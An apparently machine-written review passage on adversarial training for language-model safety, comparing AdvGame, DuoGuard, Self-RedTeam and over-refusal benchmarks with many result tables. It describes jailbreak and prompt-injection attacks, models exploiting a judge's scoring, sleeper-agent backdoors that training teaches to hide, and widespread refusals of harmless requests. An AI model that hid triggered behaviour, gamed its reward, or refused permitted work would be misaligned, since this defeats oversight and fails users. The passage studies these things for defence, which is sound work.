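In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, with separate parameters. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender.

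AdvGame also gives the attacker a different goal from that of a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which doesn't reveal a useful safety failure. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests. It succeeds with a harmful seed if the defender complies, and with a harmless seed if the defender avoids the request, so gibberish doesn't count as a success.

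At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a seed, and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge model chooses the better reply to each attack and then the more effective attack. An attack that changes the seed's purpose can't beat one that preserves it. Both models learn from these choices through direct preference optimisation.

AdvGame's defender is supposed to answer harmful requests with safe, related information, which is closer to partial help than to the refusals that Self-RedTeam rewards. To make training more stable, AdvGame generates the training examples with a moving average of each model's recent versions, so one unusual update has less effect.

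Paulus and colleagues tested which of these choices mattered. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on attacks prepared in advance:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
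| AdvGame, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| AdvGame, reinforcement learning on scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

In AdvGame, an attacker that kept improving during training roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Comparing replies in pairs and using the moving average had larger effects on all three tests, so much of AdvGame's advantage came from how the models learned from the attacks.

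The attacker that did not improve still generated new messages during training, so this experiment doesn't compare new attacks with a fixed dataset either. It shows that new attacks from an attacker that doesn't improve can produce most of the gain, at least for this model and these tests.

The version that scored replies separately got higher scores during training but did worse on the safety tests, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge's scoring. A developer who watched only the training scores could have chosen the wrong method.

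The last row shows the version closest to Self-RedTeam, although it still has separate models and different goals for the attacker. It did better than Self-RedTeam on all three tests but much worse than the complete AdvGame. The comparison is less certain because AdvGame used a larger judge model and each of its training runs could use up to 768 processor-hours (16 processors for 48 hours). Self-RedTeam's experiments generally took at most about 16 processor-hours (four processors of the same kind for two to four hours).

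AdvGame also did well when Paulus and colleagues ran new attacks against the trained models. PAIR, which writes readable attacks, succeeded 7.2% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B trained with AdvGame, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which computes strings that no person would write, succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). AdvGame trains only on readable attacks, so it offers less protection against GCG's strings.

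The results for Llama-3.1-8B were less consistent. AdvGame cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame training also reduced the model's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble attacks, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

### Training a classifier against a generator

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to train DuoGuard, a small safety classifier for English, French, German and Spanish.

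The researchers start with about 2.1 million labelled messages, 81% of them in English. A language model, the generator, rewrites each message eight times, in any of the four languages, and is supposed to preserve its label. The rewrites that fool the classifier become new training data. The researchers then train the generator to prefer these rewrites to the ones the classifier labelled correctly, while retraining the classifier from scratch on the larger dataset.

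In theory, the two models play this game:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\bigr]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and φ for the generator's. The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability for the rewritten message x̃. The second term penalises the generator for moving too far from its original way of writing, and β controls the size of the penalty.

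Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium and that repeated updates converge to it if β is suitable. Their result goes further than the Self-RedTeam theorem, which describes an equilibrium but not how to reach it. But their proof assumes that each side can choose the best possible probabilities in every round. Real models only approximate these, so the proof does not guarantee that DuoGuard's training converges.

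The version of DuoGuard with 0.5 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English tests, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters. LlamaGuard 3 scored higher on two of the six. The comparison doesn't show how much the generator contributed, because the two classifiers also had different original training data.

The generator can also introduce wrong labels. If it turns a harmful message into a harmless one, the message keeps its harmful label, and a classifier that correctly calls it safe is marked wrong. The mislabeled message then becomes training data, and the generator learns to write more like it. Deng and colleagues used filtering to make training more stable, but inherited labels remain riskier than labels that someone has checked.

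The clearest improvements were in French, German and Spanish, which had less original data than English. Scores in all three rose substantially. Only 13% of the new examples in the first round were in English, so some of this improvement may have come simply from having more data in the other languages. A control with the same number of ordinary translations would have shown whether the difficulty of the generator's examples also helped.

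## Do the gains hold against attacks that were not in the training data?

Most tests of Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and DuoGuard used fixed collections of attacks that existed before training began. A low attack success rate on such a test may be a poor guide to what happens once people start attacking the retrained model.

Suppose the bookshop assistant has learned to resist customers who pretend to be writing a quiz. The easiest test uses new quizzes about other novels. A harder test uses a tactic missing from the training data, such as a customer who claims to be the novel's translator. The hardest test uses an adaptive attacker, who talks to the retrained assistant, finds that these tactics fail, and tries others until one works or she gives up.

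Results tend to get worse in that order, as they did when Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new Rainbow Teaming search against their retrained model. The tests are hard to separate, though, because someone has to decide whether falsely claiming to be a translator is a new tactic or another excuse for asking.

### How a score can fall without much gain in robustness

A model can do well on new examples of a known attack by learning an accidental pattern. If every quiz in the training data ends with a request to check an answer sheet, the assistant can get a perfect score by refusing to look at answer sheets. On held-out quizzes from the same collection, this rule would work as well as understanding which replies give away the culprit. But the assistant would still reveal the culprit to a customer who asked for a poster instead.

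Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of their models trained on fixed prompts to this kind of overfitting. During training, these models soon gave harmless replies almost every time and refused correctly more often than the self-play models. But they usually did worse than the self-play models on attacks from outside the training data. The lack of disguised requests among the fixed prompts could also explain the difference.

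Attack success rates can also fall because of how developers choose the test. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 attacks once each, and each has a 30% chance of working per try. About 300 succeed, and the developer saves them as a test on which the original model has an attack success rate of 100%. If the developer replayed them against the same model, only about 90 would work again, so the rate would drop to 30% without any training. To avoid this mistake, the developer can measure the baseline by replaying the saved attacks against the original model.

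Fixed tests also become easier as models change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, examined a test from February 2024 that checks whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Models released within a year had near-perfect scores. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it whenever the target gave way. After a few thousand queries to the target, the attacker succeeded 45% of the time on average. Its success rate was 19% on a memory test and 77% with forbidden requests. The fixed tests had found few or no failures. Huang and colleagues did not retrain the targets, so they can't say why the scores had improved, but their results show that models with near-perfect scores on an old test can still fail often.

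### Evidence from other language tasks

Researchers have run better-controlled studies of adversarial data on tasks where each question has one right answer. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups, which all wrote questions about the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus of 15 cents for each question that a model called BERT answered wrongly. Another tried to fool a second model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model.

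The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of each kind of question, matched by passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa, a third model, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions. The middle column uses a random sample of the questions that workers wrote to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded.

| Tested on | Ordinary questions | Attempts to fool BERT | Only successful attempts |
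|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions, written to fool BERT | 20.0% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Earlier adversarial questions, written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| SQuAD | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| NewsQA | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped with other adversarial questions, including some that different workers had written to fool a different model. It also helped on DROP, whose creators had collected its questions adversarially too. But it usually hurt on ordinary questions from other sources. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones.

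The questions that had fooled BERT were usually worse training data than the random selection from the same workers. Kaushik and colleagues found that the bonus had changed what people asked about. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful adversarial ones. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers asked about them less, and a model trained on the results had few examples to learn from. Adding the 23,100 questions the researchers had started with to the adversarial ones made up some of the difference.

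One round of collection may have been too few. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) had already reported more hopeful results after three rounds, with record scores on existing tests and greater robustness. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds. Workers wrote statements about ten paragraphs, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced about 7,000 usable statements.

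Specialists wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best scores on this test. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against its own changing versions reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data, a 26% reduction in errors. Training on attacks against the unchanging model gave a result in between. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run because ordinary data stopped helping.

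The improvement did not extend to two outside datasets, where all three methods gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. Even on the ten paragraphs, with roughly 700 training examples for each, the best model remained well below the human score of 93.2%.

Some of this should apply to dialogue. People who attack a chatbot also concentrate on its current weaknesses, so their messages are a skewed sample, and the unsuccessful attempts may be worth keeping. Dinan and colleagues stopped after three rounds of attacks and Ge and colleagues after four, about when adversarial data began to help in Wallace and colleagues' experiments. The number of rounds needed won't be the same for dialogue, because it depends on how much data each round adds and how varied the task is.

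The two question-and-answer tasks also differ from dialogue because their main purpose is to answer ordinary questions, and Kaushik and colleagues' adversarial data failed to help with that. A developer who wants a chatbot to resist attacks cares more about the first rows of the table, where the gains carried over to other people's attacks. But those people wrote their questions before the new models existed, so they could not adapt them to the new models.

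### Attackers who respond to the retrained model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that 12 recently published defences were all vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Adversarial training can still reduce how often such attacks succeed. Liu and colleagues measured this by testing their models before and after self-play with three attack programs: X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, and PAIR and AutoDAN, which use single messages.

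| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

Every figure fell, but X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time against all three models, perhaps because self-play had trained them on single messages. Different judge models scored the columns (GPT-4o for X-Teaming and a HarmBench classifier for the others), so part of the gap between columns may come from the judges.

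The X-Teaming results rest on only 50 forbidden requests. Successes therefore fell from 44 to 40 for the 7B model and from 38 to 33 for the 14B model. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after training and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the 14B model, the standard error of the change is √((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.66 × 0.34) ÷ 50), or 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true change could be anywhere between a 28-point drop and an 8-point rise. For the 7B model, the interval runs from a 22-point drop to a 6-point rise. Only the 3B model's 26-point drop is clearly larger than sampling error.

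That formula treats the two sets of conversations as independent. If both versions of a model faced the same 50 requests, a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but the 7B and 14B results would still not be statistically significant. In the best case for self-play, the 14B model resisted five requests it had failed before and failed no new ones. If self-play had no effect, five changes would all go the same way one time in 16, which misses the usual threshold of one in 20. For the 7B model's four requests, the figure is one in eight. All three models improved, so self-play probably helped somewhat, but how much it helped the two larger models is unknown. With independent samples, the researchers would have needed about 320 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 76% to 66%.

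The PAIR result for the 14B model is stronger. The fall from 21.8% to 10.8% exceeds sampling error if the test used at least about 85 requests, and the version of HarmBench used in the paper's other tests contains 321 plain requests.

Liu and colleagues ran these programs only on the original and self-play models, not on the models trained on fixed prompts, so their live tests can't show whether generating attacks during training protects against an adaptive attacker better than a fixed dataset does. A model that resists one live attacker also may not resist another, as AdvGame's uneven results against PAIR and GCG showed.

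Defences for tool agents show a similar gap between prepared and adaptive attacks. These agents face prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests defences on 420 prepared cases and then against programs that revise their instructions after seeing the result. Defences that let through few of the prepared attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the adaptive test used only 40 cases from a vulnerable subset. With 20 successes out of 40, the margin of error is also about 15 points either way. The paper argues that adversarial training remains brittle when its examples cover too few strategies.

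### Retraining after the first few failures

If attackers keep finding new approaches, a developer could focus on responding quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much a system can learn from one successful example of each kind of attack. They retrained the safety classifier that reads users' messages, but not the dialogue model. The test covered six kinds of attack and three dialogue models, including GPT-4o.

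A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, with different harmful goals. The researchers fine-tuned the classifier on these and on ordinary messages. New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions succeeded 93.6% less often. If half of the attacks had worked before, 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3.2% of the altered ones would still get through.

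Training the classifier on the full set of imitations, rather than on repeated copies of the single examples, lowered the attack success rate from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over familiar and altered attacks. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. These rules worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones, as one would expect of a defence that depends on surface patterns.

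This is encouraging evidence that developers can patch a classifier with very little data, whereas retraining a dialogue model with WildTeaming took tens of thousands of examples. But Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, for example by changing the encoding or adding another instruction. They did not test attackers who adjusted to what the retrained classifier blocked, and they acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it.

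The approach also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that developers could identify harmful replies afterwards, even if not in time to stop them. That may be good enough for insults, which do limited damage before the patch arrives, but it would be a poor defence where a single reply could cause serious harm.

### Training that teaches a model to hide a failure

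A model can also pass a test because the test never includes the message that makes it fail. Hubinger and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 by training models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared and normally otherwise. They then tried to remove the bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they hid the behaviour better.

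For example, suppose someone has secretly trained the bookshop assistant to name the culprit whenever a customer mentions a purple umbrella. The developers' attacks happen to include one customer who mentions a purple hat and another who mentions a black umbrella. The assistant gives away the ending both times, because it also responds to phrases similar to its trigger. The developers then train it to decline in both conversations. It could learn never to name a culprit, but it could also learn to name one only when a customer mentions a purple umbrella. Both rules fit the new training data. The second requires a smaller change in behaviour, and it makes the failure harder to find because similar phrases no longer trigger it.

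Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers themselves, so their result doesn't show that ordinary dialogue models contain anything similar. But it shows that the attack success rate can fall while a failure remains. More attacks of the same kind would help the bookshop's developers only if one of those attacks mentioned a purple umbrella.

### What a fair test keeps the same

The measured gain from training can depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose training reduces the chance that an attack works from 20% to 5% per try. If tries are independent, an attacker with 20 tries will succeed at least once 98.8% of the time against the original model and 64.2% of the time against the retrained one. Training therefore cuts the success rate by three quarters for a single try but by only about a third over 20 tries. A developer should report both rates and give the attacker the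 same number of tries against each model.

The attacker's effort per try also matters. The stronger version of X-Teaming succeeded more than twice as often as the ordinary one against Rahman and colleagues' retrained Llama model. Huang and colleagues measure effort as the number of different queries sent to the target, which allows attackers to be compared at the same number of queries. This count leaves out the time and computing power used between queries, so the attacking model and its settings should also stay the same. The attacker should still be free to adapt to each target, which it can't do if the test only replays messages that worked on the original model.

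Using the same judge before and after training prevents a difference in strictness between judges from looking like an improvement in the model. That judge should not be the one that supplied the training rewards, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. *The Attacker Moves Second* checked every attack by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

Finally, developers need to set aside whole types of attack before training starts. Training on some quiz attacks and testing on others tests only the easiest kind of generalisation. If the false translator attack succeeds in testing and developers add examples of it to the training data, they fix a real fault, but they need another unfamiliar attack to find out whether the model has learned anything more general.

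## Does training on attacks make a model refuse harmless requests?

Training on attacks often makes a model refuse more harmless requests, and the increase can be large. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on attacks alone refused more than four-fifths of harmless requests that resembled attacks. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues had already found that training on attacks made their safety classifier raise more false alarms. Some training mixtures avoid nearly all of the increase. When it does occur, a developer who tests the wrong kind of harmless request may not notice it at all.

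### How style comes to predict a refusal

A request can sound like an attack without being one. For the bookshop assistant, there are four combinations of style and intent:

| | Harmful intent | Harmless intent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | "Who is the murderer?" | "When do you open on Sunday?" |
| Attack-like style | A quiz with an answer sheet that names the wrong culprit | A quiz about where famous authors were born |

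Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 quizzes that try to get it to reveal the culprit, each paired with a refusal, and 10,000 plain questions with ordinary answers. The rule "refuse quizzes" fits this data perfectly, and it is easier to learn than the difference between a quiz that gives away an ending and one that doesn't. Another 10,000 plain questions wouldn't help, because none of them is a quiz. But if the developers add 1,000 harmless quizzes with answers, only half of the quizzes get a refusal, so the quiz format alone no longer predicts the reply and the model has to use the content.

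Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how far refusals spread from harmful requests to the innocent wording around them. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, with this loss:

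$$L=\alpha\sum_i \ell(x^{h}_i,\,y^{r}_i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \ell(x^{b}_j,\,y^{a}_j)$$

The first sum trains the model to give refusals yʳ to harmful requests xʰ, and the second trains it to give answers yᵃ to harmless requests xᵇ. The weight α balances the two sums.

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight of the refusals, it still refused 71.4%. The rate fell to 45.4% when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned-up requests until they had little in common with the originals. The cleaned-up requests came directly from the training data, so they are close to the worst case. But in another experiment, activations for the cleaned-up requests were closer to those for harmless test questions that a model refused than to those for questions it answered.

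### Training on all four combinations

WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied Gupta and colleagues' attacks, contains every kind of request in the table. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmless requests that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, such as how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi. The program that disguised the harmful requests then applied the same tactics to the harmless ones, producing 78,706 harmless requests that look like attacks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

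The researchers trained copies of Llama 2 7B on general examples without refusals, plus different parts of WildJailbreak:

| Parts of WildJailbreak used | Success of held-out attacks | Refusal of attack-like harmless requests | Refusal of XSTest's harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful only, both styles | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
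| Attack-like harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Attack-like, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Plain harmful only | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

These results are strong evidence that the style of the training requests matters. Leaving the harmless requests out of training reduced attack success by only 1.5 points but made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. The general examples did not prevent this. Training on plain harmful requests alone caused almost none of these refusals, because it did not teach the model to associate an attack-like style with refusal.

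Leaving out the harmless half of the data raised refusals on XSTest (last column) only from 22 to 25 of the 250 questions, so a developer who checked XSTest alone would have missed the damage.

The look-alikes in the test came from the same program as those in training, so the 1.6% may not hold for other kinds. Using one look-alike per attack also doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate. Gupta and colleagues used that ratio, and their model still refused 49% of look-alikes after training. They started from a chat model that already refused 22% and trained it on only about 1,200 attacks, while the WildJailbreak experiment started from a model with no refusal training and used about 50,000 requests of each type. Either difference could explain why their model refused more.

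### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the harmless questions in *XSTest* by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings, such as "coke". Others ask about violence in a video game, a painful historical event or a fictional character's private details. They also edited questions slightly to produce 200 harmful ones, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. Without the harmful questions, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything.

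Two people marked each reply as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a refusal followed by an answer. With its original system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. With the prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a video game. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of all the harmless questions, but it fully refused 13 of the 25 about fictional characters' private details. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

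Partial refusals make results harder to compare, since a study that counted only full refusals would have reported 38% for Llama 2 instead of nearly 60%. XSTest's questions are also single English sentences in a plain style, so they don't test whether a model refuses harmless requests that are long and look like attacks, or that come late in a conversation.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70b could already answer nearly all of the harmless questions. They wanted a larger, harder test that they could keep updating, so they automated the writing. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories. It then rewrote each one as five requests that should be harmless but might still be refused. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they rejected one, a model without safety training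 answered it, and the researchers kept the rewrite if the answer was harmless. This left 80,000 requests.

The voting accepted 96% of the requests that experts labeled safe and 16% of those they labeled harmful. If 100 of 1,000 rewritten requests were still harmful, the voting would accept 864 safe ones and 16 harmful ones, so 1.8% of the accepted requests would be harmful.

Even that small a share could matter for OR-Bench-Hard-1K, the set that researchers use most. Cui and colleagues chose its roughly 1,000 requests because at least three leading models had refused them. At 1.8%, the full collection would contain about 1,400 harmful requests, more than the total number of requests in the hard set. Models are presumably more likely to refuse these than the safe ones, so some of the refusals that the hard set counts as mistakes may be correct.

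Choosing requests this way also exaggerates the refusal rates of the models that helped choose them. In the original results, Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard set and Llama-3.1-70B refused 3.0%, but neither figure measures how often the model refused ordinary users.

Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (identical rankings would give 1). But the trade-off was not the same for every model. GPT-4 Turbo and the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard set, but the GPT-4 models refused many more of the harmful requests.

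### Conflicting results for latent adversarial training

The most extreme result on XSTest comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, the method that alters a model's internal activations. These are the shares of XSTest's harmless questions that each model answered:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.4% | 55.2% |
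| Self-RedTeam | 94.8% | 96.4% |

A score of 0.4% means that the Llama model answered one question out of 250, which would make it useless as an assistant. But this comparison comes from the paper that introduced Self-RedTeam. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* had reported almost no increase in refusals. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 96.2% for Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 99.8% for Llama 3 8B. Ordinary refusal training, without attacks on the activations, lowered Llama 2's compliance further, to 93.6%.

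The two studies used different tests. In the earlier one, GPT-4 wrote harmless requests in the style of the harmful training requests, and a program counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, so it would have missed refusals worded unusually. Neither study tested the other's models. Liu and colleagues also say that latent adversarial training is sensitive to technical choices, such as which layers to alter. A method that needs careful tuning may do badly when a competing team runs it, so the 0.4% is better evidence that the method can fail than that it usually fails.

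The Llama model complied with 82.4% of WildJailbreak's long, elaborate but harmless imitations of attacks, while refusing almost all of XSTest's short, direct questions. The method's original training data paired direct harmful requests with refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse short questions about alarming subjects. The results may also differ because the two tests scored replies differently.

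### Where self-play increased refusals

Self-RedTeam rewards the defender for answering harmless messages, and this worked well for models that already had safety training. It worked less well for the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost its refusals. These are that model's results on WildJailbreak after different kinds of training:

| Training | Success of attacks | Compliance with harmless look-alikes |
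|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed prompts | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary examples | 43.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples (the full method) | 24.0% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

Every version of the model that resisted more attacks also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled attacks. The full method was safer than training on fixed prompts, but at least partly because it made the model more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. Rewarding the model for answering harmless messages did not prevent this, possibly because it had to learn to refuse almost from scratch and an attack-like style was the easiest cue.

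Private reasoning before each reply considerably reduced refusals of the look-alikes. Without it, even the Llama model with its safety training intact answered only 52.8% of them, compared with 93.6% under the full method. The version without reasoning still answered 98.5% of XSTest's harmless questions, so XSTest again did not reveal the problem.

### How often current models refuse

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) describes sending 7,664 requests from ten public collections to six production models in August 2026. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They answered almost all of the harmless requests in the older over-refusal collections, so developers can no longer learn much about the best models from those collections.

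More specialised tests still find very high refusal rates, at least for some models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models 12 harmless prompts about biology research, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each prompt accounts for about 8 points of a model's rate, so the figures are imprecise, but both models clearly refused too many harmless requests on this subject.

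*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused nearly every case on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, while GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, found refusal rates of 80.2% for Fable 5 and 64.0% for Opus 5. The rates for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were both about 41%. The other 16 models in the test had no refusals by model providers.

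Much of this probably has little to do with how the dialogue models were trained. Fable 5's refusals on the diagnosis test contained no text, which suggests a separate safety classifier blocked the requests before the model could reply. On another medical test, 39 of its 305 refused replies contained substantial clinical reasoning, but the system blocked those too. *GlobeBench* notes that such classifiers keep a safety margin and can block harmless work such as IT administration. Jordan counted classifier blocks separately from refusals, which is one reason a model can look permissive in one study and very restrictive in another.

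Earlier messages also affect refusals. Jordan wrote 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a class of institutions, and put them to nine models. When a neutral question on the same topic came first, all nine models answered less often, by an average of about 18 percentage points. Having just refused a more extreme version of the question affected the models differently. Opus 5's compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

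The low starting rates do not represent everyday use, because Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. A model may also have good reason not to name the worst institution of its kind. But the changes show that a model's answer to a message sent alone may not reliably predict its answer to the same message later in a conversation.

### Differences between languages and groups

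Models often fail to refuse harmful requests in languages with little training text, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also refuse fewer harmless requests in those languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests in such languages, far below their refusal rates for harmful ones. A study of African languages cited in *PowerBench* (2026) found no clear difference from English in how often models refused harmless requests.

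The effect of a request's language on refusals can depend on the subject. *PowerBench* cites Pan and Xu, who found that Chinese-made models were more likely to refuse questions about Chinese politics when asked in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench* tested 22 models on other subjects, and their refusal rate for requests in Chinese was close to the average for eight languages.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. This is a useful task to test because the input is offensive but the request would make it less so. Some models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish. The length of the text did not explain the refusals, and the researchers suspect that informal or idiomatic expressions were the cause.

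There is less evidence on whether models refuse some groups of users more than others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) assigned models personas from different social groups, then gave them ordinary classification tasks. On average, models wrongly refused 14.7% of the time when judging whether text was offensive, but only 1.4% when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, the rate ranged from 0% for some models to 87.4% for the worst. These results don't show how models treat users from those groups, because the study varied the model's persona rather than the user's identity.

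### Which remedies work?

Look-alike data has the best evidence behind it, and relevance seems to matter more than quantity. Xue and colleagues compared two sets of harmless training examples. One contained about 22,000 general instructions, and the other contained 248 examples made from the harmful training requests with the harmful part removed. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3:

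| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of OR-Bench's hard requests | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusal of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Success of harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did much better on harmless requests, at a modest cost in safety. But the comparison probably flatters them. A model that refuses 96% of mathematics problems after training on 22,000 answered instructions has had its refusals weighted far too heavily, and better settings might have helped the general examples. The matched examples also left a serious problem, since the model still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard requests. (The paper says that its method brought refusals below their level before training, but its own results show otherwise.)

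If developers reward a model for answering harmless requests, they don't have to write every answer themselves. In the WaltzRL experiments, such a reward was enough to cut a single model's over-refusal by about two-thirds. The method still needs harmless requests in the right style and a judge that can recognise them. If the judge labels a harmless quiz as harmful, Self-RedTeam rewards the defender for refusing it.

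Revising replies adds another chance to correct a refusal, but WaltzRL's second model lowered over-refusal by only one more point. A developer whose only problem is over-refusal would probably get most of the benefit from the reward alone, without running two models.

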